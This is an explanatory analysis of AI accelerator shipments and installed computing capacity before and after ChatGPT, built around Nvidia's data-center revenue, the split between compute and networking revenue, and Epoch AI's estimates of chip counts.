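# AI accelerator shipments and installed computing capacity before and after 2023

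## What is counted, and what faster growth would look like

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Training a model and running it afterwards, which is called inference, both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and an accelerator does many thousands of them at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which descends from chips for video games. Nvidia, the largest seller, now builds special versions for data centers. Companies bought accelerators for AI through the late 2010s, and began buying far more after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) traces the investment boom in AI computing to that launch. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, press reports and analysts' figures.

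The boom may have permanently raised the rate at which the amount of AI hardware grows, or it may have caused a single jump to a higher level, followed by growth at about the old rate. These two possibilities look much alike for the first few years, and the choice of what to count can change the answer.

### Who designs, makes and buys the chips

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design GPUs and sell them on the open market. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. These are custom chips, meaning accelerators that a cloud or internet company designs largely for its own use. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the chip company Broadcom does the TPU's physical design, places the factory orders and sells the finished chips to Google. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series.

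Most of these companies own no chip factory. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge accelerators, with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest supplier allows. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its filing for the year to January 2026, put manufacturing lead times at more than twelve months for some products. With a lead time that long, a jump in orders in December 2022 might not have shown up in deliveries until late 2023.

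The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller cloud firms that rent out accelerators, AI developers, ordinary businesses and governments hold most of the rest. Many chips reach their owners indirectly. Nvidia's annual report says its direct customers include server makers, which build the GPUs into machines and resell them (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia can therefore book a sale well before anyone switches the chip on.

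### Adding unlike chips together

Makers state a chip's peak speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Totals that combine chips from different years need a unit like this, because the chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean much. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, and Epoch AI puts the H100's computation per dollar at seventeen times the P100's. Since the H100 also cost about six times as much, it is about a hundred times as fast, partly because it works with shorter, less exact numbers.

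Totals in raw FLOP/s run to more than twenty digits, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which uses eight binary digits per number. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used accelerator in 2023 and 2024. The choice does not affect growth factors, since a different reference chip would rescale every year's total equally.

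Counts in H100-equivalents compare chips by peak arithmetic speed, but in practice slow memory or slow links between chips often limit a system. An estimate by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is that over one year the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6×, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. So a growth factor in H100-equivalents can badly understate the growth in useful output. H100-equivalents are still the practical unit for a comparison across a decade, because makers publish a peak speed for every chip.

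### The generations, and where ChatGPT falls among them

Nvidia brings out its data-center GPUs in named generations, each much faster than the last.

| Generation | Main chips | First shipments | Reached volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | 2017 | Late 2017 to 2018 |
| Ampere | A100 | June 2020 | Second half of 2020 |
| Hopper | H100, later H200 | October 2022 | 2023 |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Late 2024 | 2025 |
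| Rubin | Rubin GPU | Second half of 2026 | Late 2026 |

The V100 was Nvidia's first GPU with Tensor Cores, circuits designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that its new Rubin systems had shipped, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported nearly $20 billion of Rubin revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the quarter.

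ChatGPT came out within about two months of the first H100 shipments. By January 2023, according to commentary that Epoch AI collected, Nvidia was already earning much more from the H100 than from the A100. This overlap makes it hard to attribute changes in 2023 to ChatGPT. Nvidia would have had a far faster chip to sell that year even without ChatGPT, so the computing power sold would have risen even if the number of chips had not.

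New chip generations also make growth uneven. Growth looks fast in a year when a new chip takes over and slow in the year before a launch, whatever the trend. The gap between the first V100s and the first A100s was almost three years, and the gap between Blackwell and Rubin is a little under two. In October 2026, Epoch AI found hints that growth had slowed further since 2024, but the change was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin.

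Nvidia's fiscal years are easy to misread because they end in late January and are named for the calendar year in which they end. Fiscal 2023 closed on 29 January 2023 (Nvidia, 2023) and fiscal 2024 on 28 January 2024 (Nvidia, 2024), so fiscal 2024 is roughly calendar 2023. Fiscal 2023 includes only the first two months after ChatGPT's release and is therefore the last year of the "before" period.

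### Revenue, units, additions and installed capacity

People who write about AI hardware readily switch between revenue, units shipped, computing power added and installed capacity, but these four measures can move in different directions.

Many estimates start from Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes it every quarter, but its data-center figure includes cables, switches and other networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that compute revenue, the part that comes from chips and servers, has made up 80 to 85% of the total in recent years. Units shipped is the number of chips. Computing power added, or additions for short, is the number of chips of each type multiplied by the speed of that type. If a customer switches from P100s to H100s on a fixed budget, Nvidia's revenue from that customer stays flat, the number of chips falls to a sixth, and additions rise seventeenfold. Chip counts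 and computing power can also give different market shares in the same year. Nvidia accounted for about half of the accelerators shipped by late 2025, but over 66% of the computing power.

Additions are a flow, so many H100-equivalents per quarter or per year. Installed capacity is a stock, the computing power of all chips shipped so far less those that their owners have retired:

capacity this year = capacity last year + additions − retirements

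Nobody publishes figures for chip retirements, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals because it considers them small. Recent growth rates support this. If additions have grown by the same factor g every year for a long time, chips more than n years old make up 1/gⁿ of everything ever shipped. Chips more than three years old are therefore about 6% of the total at a growth factor of 2.5, too few for retirements to matter much, but about 30% at a factor of 1.5. If growth was slower before 2023, estimates of installed capacity for those years depend more on guesses about how long chips last. Owners do seem to keep old chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the price of renting an A100, a chip from 2020, had risen nearly 15% since the start of the year.

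The term "installed" is also slightly too strong, because Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for use, and some of them are waiting for a building or a power connection. Nvidia warned investors in the same filing that shortages of data centers, energy and capital could delay its customers' deployments.

### Rate, level and surge

A growth factor is one year's figure divided by the previous year's. In a rise in rate, growth factors go up and stay up. In a rise in level, the series jumps above its old trend once and then grows at about its earlier factor, so it stays above that trend. A temporary surge is a year or so of unusually high growth factors. If growth then returns to the old factor, the result is a rise in level. If buyers had only brought forward purchases they would have made anyway, growth would fall below the old factor for a while and the series would return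 to its old trend.

Suppose, as an invented example, that additions double every year except one, when they grow sixfold, and that nobody retires a chip.

| Year | Additions | Growth factor of additions | Installed capacity | Growth factor of capacity | Capacity without the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 7 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 15 | 2.1 | 15 |
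| 5 | 48 | 6.0 | 63 | 4.2 | 31 |
| 6 | 96 | 2.0 | 159 | 2.5 | 63 |
| 7 | 192 | 2.0 | 351 | 2.2 | 127 |

After year 5, buyers in this example go back to doubling their purchases each year. Yet installed capacity grows 2.5× in year 6 and 2.2× in year 7, against 2.1× in year 4, so anyone who looked only at capacity might well conclude that growth had sped up. Additions in year 5 are three times what the old trend would have given (48 instead of 16), but capacity is only about twice its old trend because it still includes the 15 units from earlier years. While capacity catches up to three times its old trend, it must grow faster than 2×. The first rows show a milder distortion. Because capacity starts from zero, its growth factor begins at 3.0 and falls towards 2, even though additions double steadily. Any real series that begins counting in a recent year has the same flaw.

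If additions instead triple every year from year 5 on (24, 72, 216), their growth rate has truly risen. Installed capacity is then 39, 111 and 327, and the year 7 total is only about 7% below the 351 in the table. The two cases are easier to distinguish by the yearly growth factor of installed capacity, which rises towards 3 when additions triple (2.6, 2.8, 2.9) and falls towards 2 after the one-time jump.

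Nvidia told investors in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that its data-center business had grown nearly 13× since ChatGPT emerged in fiscal 2023. That averages about 2.35× a year over three years, but the total alone doesn't show whether growth was steady or much faster in one year than in the other two.

Statisticians meet this problem whenever they ask whether a new law or a new drug policy changed a trend, and the model in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* has a separate term for each possibility:

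Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Y is the quantity of interest in year t, T is the time of the interruption, D is 0 before it and 1 after it, and ε is noise. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ the change in level and β₃ the change in slope. For something that grows by multiplication, Y should be the logarithm of additions, because steady growth then becomes a straight line. With base-2 logarithms and the interruption at the end of year 4, the table gives β₁ = 1, β₂ ≈ 1.58 (a threefold step up) and β₃ = 0, while the tripling case gives β₂ = 0 and β₃ ≈ 0.58. An analyst can also leave out the level term or the slope term, and *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* ties that choice to the effect the analyst expects beforehand. The choice matters a lot with so few years since 2022, because a one-time jump would look like faster growth in a model with no level term.

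The real figures do contain a jump. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that quarterly additions grew about 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Judging whether 2.5× is faster than before requires the growth rate for the years up to 2022, but the data behind the estimate begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the other designers. The earlier rate has to come from a longer record, and the longest that any of these companies publishes is Nvidia's revenue.

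## Nvidia's data-center revenue before and after 2023

Nvidia has reported data-center revenue separately for more than a decade. The yearly totals are audited, which makes them the most reliable long series on AI hardware. The totals in the table below come from Nvidia's annual reports, except for the last year's. Nvidia (2026) announced that total, $193.7 billion, in February.

| Fiscal year | Roughly the calendar year | Data-center revenue ($ billion) | Growth factor |
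|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2016 | 0.83 | 2.45 |
| 2018 | 2017 | 1.93 | 2.33 |
| 2019 | 2018 | 2.93 | 1.52 |
| 2020 | 2019 | 2.98 | 1.02 |
| 2021 | 2020 | 6.70 | 2.24 |
| 2022 | 2021 | 10.6 | 1.58 |
| 2023 | 2022 | 15.0 | 1.41 |
| 2024 | 2023 | 47.5 | 3.17 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 115 | 2.42 |
| 2026 | 2025 | 194 | 1.68 |

Nvidia's data-center revenue grew every year before 2023, but unevenly. It more than doubled in three of those years and barely grew in fiscal 2020, when the V100 was getting old and the A100 had not yet shipped. Revenue grew by an average factor of 1.62 a year from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2023, but the average is 1.72 if measured from fiscal 2016 and 1.51 if measured from fiscal 2018. Later growth is therefore faster only if it exceeds a baseline between 1.5 and 1.7, and comparisons with that baseline should take into account that growth in single years ranged from 1.0 to 2.4.

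Fiscal 2024 is outside that range. Fiscal 2025, at 2.42, is about level with the best of the earlier years, although Nvidia was by then growing from a base more than fifty times larger. Fiscal 2026, at 1.68, is typical of the earlier years.

### What Mellanox does to the earlier figures

In fiscal 2021, one of the strong years before ChatGPT, Nvidia's data-center revenue was 2.24 times the previous year's. The growth came from both the launch of the A100 and an acquisition. In April 2020 Nvidia completed its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of the fast switches, cables and adapters that connect servers, and from then on it counted Mellanox's sales as data-center revenue.

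Mellanox contributed roughly a tenth of Nvidia's $16.7 billion total revenue in fiscal 2021, or about $1.7 billion. Without it, data-center revenue would have been about $5 billion, which is about 1.7 times the fiscal 2020 figure. Growth in fiscal 2022 needs a smaller correction, because that year includes twelve months of Mellanox revenue and fiscal 2021 includes only nine. Adding the missing quarter to fiscal 2021 lowers the growth factor for fiscal 2022 from 1.58 to about 1.5.

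Comparing only compute revenue, from chips and servers, gives a cleaner measure of growth because it leaves out the networking revenue added by the purchase. Nvidia sold almost no networking equipment in fiscal 2017, so almost all of that year's $0.83 billion in data-center revenue came from compute. Compute revenue reached $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, growing about 1.55× a year over six years. The purchase therefore made pre-2023 growth look slightly faster than it was.

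### The break in 2023, quarter by quarter

The change was more abrupt than the yearly figures show. According to Nvidia's quarterly reports, it happened in a single quarter, which ended on 30 July 2023.

| Quarter to | Data-center revenue ($ billion) | Change on the previous quarter | Growth factor on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 3.75 | +15% | 1.83 |
| July 2022 | 3.81 | +1% | 1.61 |
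| October 2022 | 3.83 | +1% | 1.31 |
| January 2023 | 3.62 | −6% | 1.11 |
| April 2023 | 4.28 | +18% | 1.14 |
| July 2023 | 10.3 | +141% | 2.71 |
| October 2023 | 14.5 | +41% | 3.79 |
| January 2024 | 18.4 | +27% | 5.09 |
| April 2024 | 22.6 | +23% | 5.27 |

Nvidia's data-center revenue was flat through 2022, and its year-over-year growth fell from 83% to 11% over four quarters. Some of the slowdown may have come from buyers waiting for the H100. ChatGPT came out in the middle of the quarter ending in January 2023, and revenue fell that quarter.

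Data-center revenue rose modestly in the quarter to April 2023. In May, Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter to July, but actual revenue was $13.5 billion. Data-center revenue was 2.4 times the previous quarter's. Nvidia could deliver so soon, despite long lead times, because it already had H100 orders with its suppliers that it could enlarge.

Quarter-on-quarter growth then fell steadily, from 141% to 23% by the quarter to April 2024. Year-on-year growth kept rising over the same months and peaked in that quarter, when revenue was 5.27 times its level a year earlier. The sharpest quarterly rise had come nine months before, but a jump affects year-on-year comparisons for four quarters, so headlines kept reporting record growth well into 2024 while quarterly growth was slowing.

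### The slowdown into 2025 and the speed-up of 2026

| Quarter to | Data-center revenue ($ billion) | Change on the previous quarter | Growth factor on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 26.3 | +16% | 2.54 |
| October 2024 | 30.8 | +17% | 2.12 |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | +16% | 1.93 |
| April 2025 | 39.1 | +10% | 1.73 |
| July 2025 | 41.1 | +5% | 1.56 |
| October 2025 | 51.2 | +25% | 1.66 |
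| January 2026 | 62.3 | +22% | 1.75 |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | +21% | 1.92 |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | +18% | 2.17 |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | +21% | 2.10 |

By July 2025, revenue was growing 5% a quarter and 56% a year, a rate that would have been normal in 2021. US export rules caused part of the slowdown. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, to comply with the rules on sales to China, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for that too. Dafinchi's *NVDA (2026 - Q2)*, a digest of Nvidia's results, reports that the July quarter's 56% growth came despite a $4 billion fall in H20 sales. Without that fall, revenue would have been about $45 billion and annual growth about 70%.

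Growth then picked up again in the autumn of 2025, when Blackwell was shipping in volume. Nvidia (2025) reported data-center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025, about 25% more than in the previous quarter, and revenue has since risen by 18% to 22% every quarter. Year-on-year, revenue did not more than double until the quarter to July 2026.

Data-center revenue grew at a rate of 1.7× a year between January 2024 and July 2025, and 2.2× a year between July 2025 and October 2026. Export rules on the H20 reduced revenue by $4 billion in the July 2025 quarter, which ends the first period and starts the second. With that $4 billion added back, the rates are about 1.8× and 2.0×, so growth did speed up, but most of the apparent change comes from that quarter.

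Nvidia's new Rubin generation brought in nearly $20 billion in the latest quarter, its first of production shipments. That was more than the whole $18.6 billion rise in data-center revenue, so revenue from Nvidia's other data-center products, mostly Blackwell, fell slightly from the previous quarter.

### Separating chips from cables

Nvidia's compute and networking revenue have grown at very different speeds. Its annual reports give the split for fiscal 2023 to 2025, and for some later quarters the split can be worked out from networking figures that Nvidia gave with its results. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported networking revenue of $7.3 billion for the quarter to July 2025, BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* reported $8.2 billion for the next quarter, and PulseAugur's *Nvidia reports record revenue, signals AI spending shift beyond GPUs* reported $14.8 billion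 for the quarter to April 2026.

| Period | Compute ($ billion) | Networking ($ billion) | Compute's share | Growth factor of compute | Growth factor of networking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 75% | – | – |
| Fiscal 2024 | 38.9 | 8.6 | 82% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 102 | 13.0 | 89% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 33.8 | 7.3 | 82% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 43.0 | 8.2 | 84% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
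| Quarter to April 2026 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 80% | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Total data-center revenue understates how fast chip sales grew in 2023 and 2024, because customers were mainly buying chips. Compute revenue rose ninefold in two years, while the total rose less than eightfold. Since the middle of 2025, the total has overstated growth in chip sales. Networking supplied more than a quarter of the increase in data-center revenue between the quarter ending in April 2025 and the quarter ending in April 2026. Without networking, revenue grew by a factor of 1.8 rather than 1.9. Growth in compute revenue also accelerated, but by less than growth in the total.

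On its investor call for the October 2025 quarter, Nvidia attributed the surge in networking revenue to its NVLink equipment, which connects the GPUs inside a rack so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia counts the switches for those links as networking, so a customer who buys a rack pays for more networking per GPU than one who bought separate servers in 2023. Chips made up 89% of data-center revenue in fiscal 2025, and applying that share to early 2026 revenue would overestimate chip sales by about a tenth.

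Nvidia has made this correction harder. Starting with the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) divides data-center revenue by type of customer, into "Hyperscale" for the hyperscalers and "ACIE" for AI clouds, industrial firms and enterprises. The revenue tables in its filing for the quarter to July use the same division (Nvidia, 2026). The "Compute & Networking" segment remains, but it combines compute with networking and also includes automotive products. Nvidia still gave a networking figure when it presented the April quarter. For later quarters, the filed tables alone don't give compute revenue, so one has to assume compute's share.

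Nvidia recast its older quarters to match the new format. The data-center total for the July 2025 quarter is still $41.1 billion, as Nvidia (2025) originally announced.

### Guidance and commitments for 2027 and after

Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the quarter ending in January 2027, 12% more than in the quarter ending in October. But that quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, because fiscal 2027 is a 53-week year. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

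Nvidia's forecasts clearly aren't its best guesses, so the fall in growth from 20% to 4% that its latest forecast implies probably overstates the slowdown. It forecast $65 billion for the quarter to January 2026 and made $68.1 billion. It forecast $78 billion for the next quarter and $91 billion for the one after, and made $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion. In August, Nvidia (2026) forecast $108 billion for the quarter to October, and it made $115.8 billion. Each result was 5 to 7% above the forecast. If Nvidia beat its forecast for the quarter to January 2027 by a similar margin, revenue per week would grow 9 to 11%, still slower than in any quarter since July 2025.

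Data centers accounted for 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. If that share holds, the guidance implies data-center revenue of about $393 billion for fiscal 2027, which is 2.0 times the previous year's, or 1.98 times without the extra week.

Nvidia has published its first forecast for a whole year ahead. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reported in August that the company expected revenue to grow 70% in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027. Nvidia raised that to about 75% in November. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, attributed the 70% to limited supply. Customers' forecasts to Nvidia pointed to a doubling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. A company's account of how much more it could sell is not strong evidence, but Nvidia's purchase contracts are better evidence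 because it has to pay for what it orders.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion at the end of October. According to Tom's Hardware, $69 billion of the October total falls due in the rest of fiscal 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later.

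The $203 billion that Nvidia has already contracted to spend is about what it would need to meet its own forecast. If revenue in the quarter ending in January matches Nvidia's guidance, the total for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth the next year would raise it to roughly $740 billion. Nvidia expects a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) of 72 to 73%, so the products would cost it $200 to $208 billion. The match is rough because some of the $203 billion will pay for stock that Nvidia sells in a later year, and the cost of products includes items such as tariffs and warranties. It still suggests that Nvidia has placed orders to support its forecast of 75% growth.

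The commitments are weaker evidence about quantities. Most of the recent increase is for memory, which has become scarce and expensive, so an unknown part of the rise from $119 billion to $390 billion reflects higher prices for the same parts. The commitments also bind Nvidia but not its customers, so if demand failed in 2027, Nvidia would be stuck with the components. This happened on a small scale with the H20, when Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of excess stock and orders.

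### What revenue cannot show

Nvidia plans to raise its prices for fiscal 2028, so some of the 75% revenue growth will come from customers paying more for each system. It has not said how much prices will rise or for which products. It has been absorbing higher component costs on orders it had already accepted, and therefore expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71 or 72% in the January quarter.

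Compute revenue is not a pure measure of GPU sales either. It includes whole servers, with their processors, memory and casing, and growing sales of products that are not GPUs. Nvidia sells its Vera processor on its own and expects its revenue from such general-purpose processors to more than double in fiscal 2028. In the summer of 2026 it began full production of an inference chip built on technology licensed from the start-up Groq. Because the mix of products changes each year, any conversion of revenue into chip numbers relies on a guess about that mix.

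In 2026 Nvidia began to support its customers' purchases on a large scale. By the end of July it held $99 billion of equity investments in companies in its ecosystem and had promised another $25 billion. It had also committed $36 billion under a new arrangement with some AI clouds (firms that rent out accelerators), in which the cloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia agrees to rent the capacity if nobody else does. Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data-center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. Critics call this support circular financing. It probably matters most among the smaller customers. Sales to the ACIE group, which includes the AI clouds, nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, while sales to hyperscalers grew by a factor of 1.7.

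Large, creditworthy customers are also taking longer to pay. The money customers owed Nvidia rose 64% between January and July 2026, compared with a 41% rise in quarterly revenue, and Nvidia attributes this to longer payment terms on large multi-quarter contracts.

A GPU bought on credit provides the same computing capacity as one bought with cash. But easy credit terms can lead customers to buy earlier than they otherwise would, and in that case some of the growth in 2026 comes at the expense of later years. This effect can't be seen in revenue figures until those years.

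Nvidia's revenue also excludes other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which add to the world's computing capacity. If hyperscalers move part of their spending to custom chips, Nvidia's growth factor will understate the growth in total computing capacity, most of all in the years when the shift happens. On the November 2026 call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against these chips. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, mostly avoided the question.

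The largest omission from the revenue figures is chip speed. Computation per dollar rose seventeenfold from the P100 to the H100, or about 1.6× a year, so the FLOP/s sold must have grown much faster than compute revenue, which grew by an average of 1.55× a year before 2023. Because the gain came in steps, dividing revenue by an average price gives poor estimates of chip sales in any year when two generations overlap. A usable count has to start from which chips Nvidia sold in each quarter, and at what price.

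## How many Nvidia chips were shipped

Nvidia does not publish how many data-center GPUs it ships each year, so outside analysts estimate the number. The most quoted estimate comes from TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, which put 2023 shipments at 3.76 million, 42% more than in 2022 (Data Center Dynamics, 2024). Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024) gives the 2022 figure as 2.64 million and reports that TechInsights' revenue estimates rose from $10.9 billion to $36.2 billion. By these estimates, revenue grew 3.3× while the number of GPUs grew 1.4×.

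### Why revenue tripled while units grew 42%

The average price per GPU rose from about $4,100 to about $9,600, partly because of the switch from the A100, which sold for $10,000 or a little more, to the H100. *Nvidia shipped 3.76M data center GPUs in 2023* (Morales, 2024) put the price of an H100 card at over $30,000.

But $4,100 is far below the price of even an A100, so most of the GPUs that TechInsights counted in 2022 must have been cheaper models. Nvidia's data-center range runs from entry-level to high-end chips, according to I-Connect007's *Strong Cloud AI Server Demand Propels NVIDIA's FY2Q24 Data Center Business*. In 2023 the market research firm TrendForce expected Nvidia to favor the H100 over the A100 because it earned more on the H100. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia was promoting the L40S as its main mid-range chip.

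A 42% rise in all data-center GPUs is compatible with more than a doubling of flagships, Nvidia's fastest AI chips and the ones that matter most for AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that flagships averaged $12,000 in 2022 and $25,000 in 2023, and that every cheaper GPU sold for $2,000. To match TechInsights' totals, flagships would have made up about 21% of units in 2022 and 33% in 2023. Their number would have risen from about 560,000 to 1.25 million, while the number of cheaper GPUs grew by only a fifth.

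This explanation rests on prices, because neither Data Center Dynamics nor Wallstreetcn lists the models that TechInsights counted, but server counts also give it some support. TrendForce (2023) projected shipments of about 1.18 million AI servers in 2023, up 34.5% from the year before, which is close to TechInsights' growth rate for GPUs. Even if a third of those servers held custom chips, the rest would have averaged only about five GPUs each. A standard H100 server holds eight, so many of the servers probably held a few cheaper cards.

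Some published details of the TechInsights count are clearly wrong. Wallstreetcn and eTeknix's *Nvidia Ships Nearly 4 Million Data-Center GPUs in 2023* both put AMD's shipments at about 500,000 and Intel's at 400,000, but the total of 3.85 million for all makers leaves only 90,000 for the two together. Both figures probably have an extra zero. TechInsights' own *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024) puts the whole 2023 market at $17.7 billion and Nvidia's share at 65%, or about $11.5 billion. Nvidia reported $38.9 billion of compute revenue for roughly the same year, so the $36.2 billion figure is a much better estimate of its GPU sales. The smaller figure may use a narrower definition.

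### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI counts only Nvidia's flagship AI GPUs and estimates their number from Nvidia's compute revenue. It assumes that 95 to 99% of this revenue came from hardware, because software and cloud services brought in only about $2 billion in 2024, when compute revenue was about $100 billion.

Epoch AI then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives often give partial figures on earnings calls. They reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025, and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Where their statements were vaguer, Epoch AI uses launch dates and its own judgment. It sets the share of some minor chips, including the L40, to zero.

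Next comes a price range for each model, which Epoch AI assembles from press reports, analysts' estimates and a few remarks by Nvidia.

| Chip | Assumed price range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H800 | $25,000–35,000 | $29,600 |
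| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

The midpoints are geometric means (the square root of the product of the low and high prices), which suit quantities that are uncertain by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount.

Blackwell prices took the most work to estimate, because customers mostly buy the GPUs in racks of 72. Estimates for a B200 rack run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but part of that pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately. Epoch AI also estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75 to 80%. It gave more weight to the rack prices. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, which adds about $6,000 to the price at $15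 a gigabyte and a 75% margin.

Server sales also make the H100's price harder to estimate. An eight-GPU server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone, so Nvidia earns more per chip when it sells the whole server. But most customers buy their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro. According to one 2023 estimate, about 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from servers it packaged itself. If that is right, the non-GPU parts of those servers accounted for less than 10% of data-center revenue.

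Epoch AI estimates the number of chips shipped of each model by dividing the model's revenue by its price. Because it uses a range of prices, it publishes 90% intervals, and in most of them the upper bound is about twice the lower. It converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each quarter, which slightly smooths out sudden changes like the jump in mid-2023.

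A percentage error in price affects a growth factor only if the error changes from year to year. Epoch AI is less sure of the H100's average price in 2023, when the chip was scarce, than in later years.

### Fiscal 2024 in numbers

Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2024 was $38.9 billion. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of sales in this period to the H100, or $31.1 billion. At $30,700 each, that is about 1.01 million H100s. Using the low and high ends of the price range gives 1.15 million and 890,000, respectively.

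The other $7.8 billion came from A100s and from the A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia would have sold about 640,000 of these chips if all of that revenue had come from A100s and A800s, or about 260,000 if it had all come from H800s. Total flagship shipments were therefore between 1.3 and 1.65 million, less than half of TechInsights' 3.76 million.

TechInsights and Epoch AI attributed similar revenue, $36.2 billion and $38.9 billion respectively, to very different numbers of chips. TechInsights evidently included cheaper cards, while Epoch AI assumed that they brought in nothing. The two million or more cheaper GPUs must have earned Nvidia something, and that revenue should be subtracted from the flagships' total. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion in 2023. If that revenue were subtracted from the H100's share, the count of H100s would fall by 6 to 10%.

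The error is probably larger for 2022, when the average GPU in TechInsights' count sold for much less. Epoch AI's method may therefore overstate the number of flagship chips in 2022 and understate how fast that number grew in 2023.

### The check against Nvidia's own totals

At an Nvidia conference in Washington in late October 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang gave cumulative totals for two GPU generations, Hopper and Blackwell. He put Hopper shipments at four million. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported that Hopper had brought in $100 billion and that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. All these figures exclude China.

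The Blackwell figure of six million needs to be halved to give the number of GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU joins two dies, each a single piece of silicon, in one package. Nvidia noted on Huang's slide that Blackwell and Rubin are "2 GPUs per chip", so Epoch AI treats the figure as a count of dies and compares its own estimate with three million GPUs.

| Shipped outside China by October 2025 | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
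|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

Rounding could explain the Hopper gap but not the Blackwell gap. The 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs contain about five million dies, which a chief executive would be unlikely to round up to six million.

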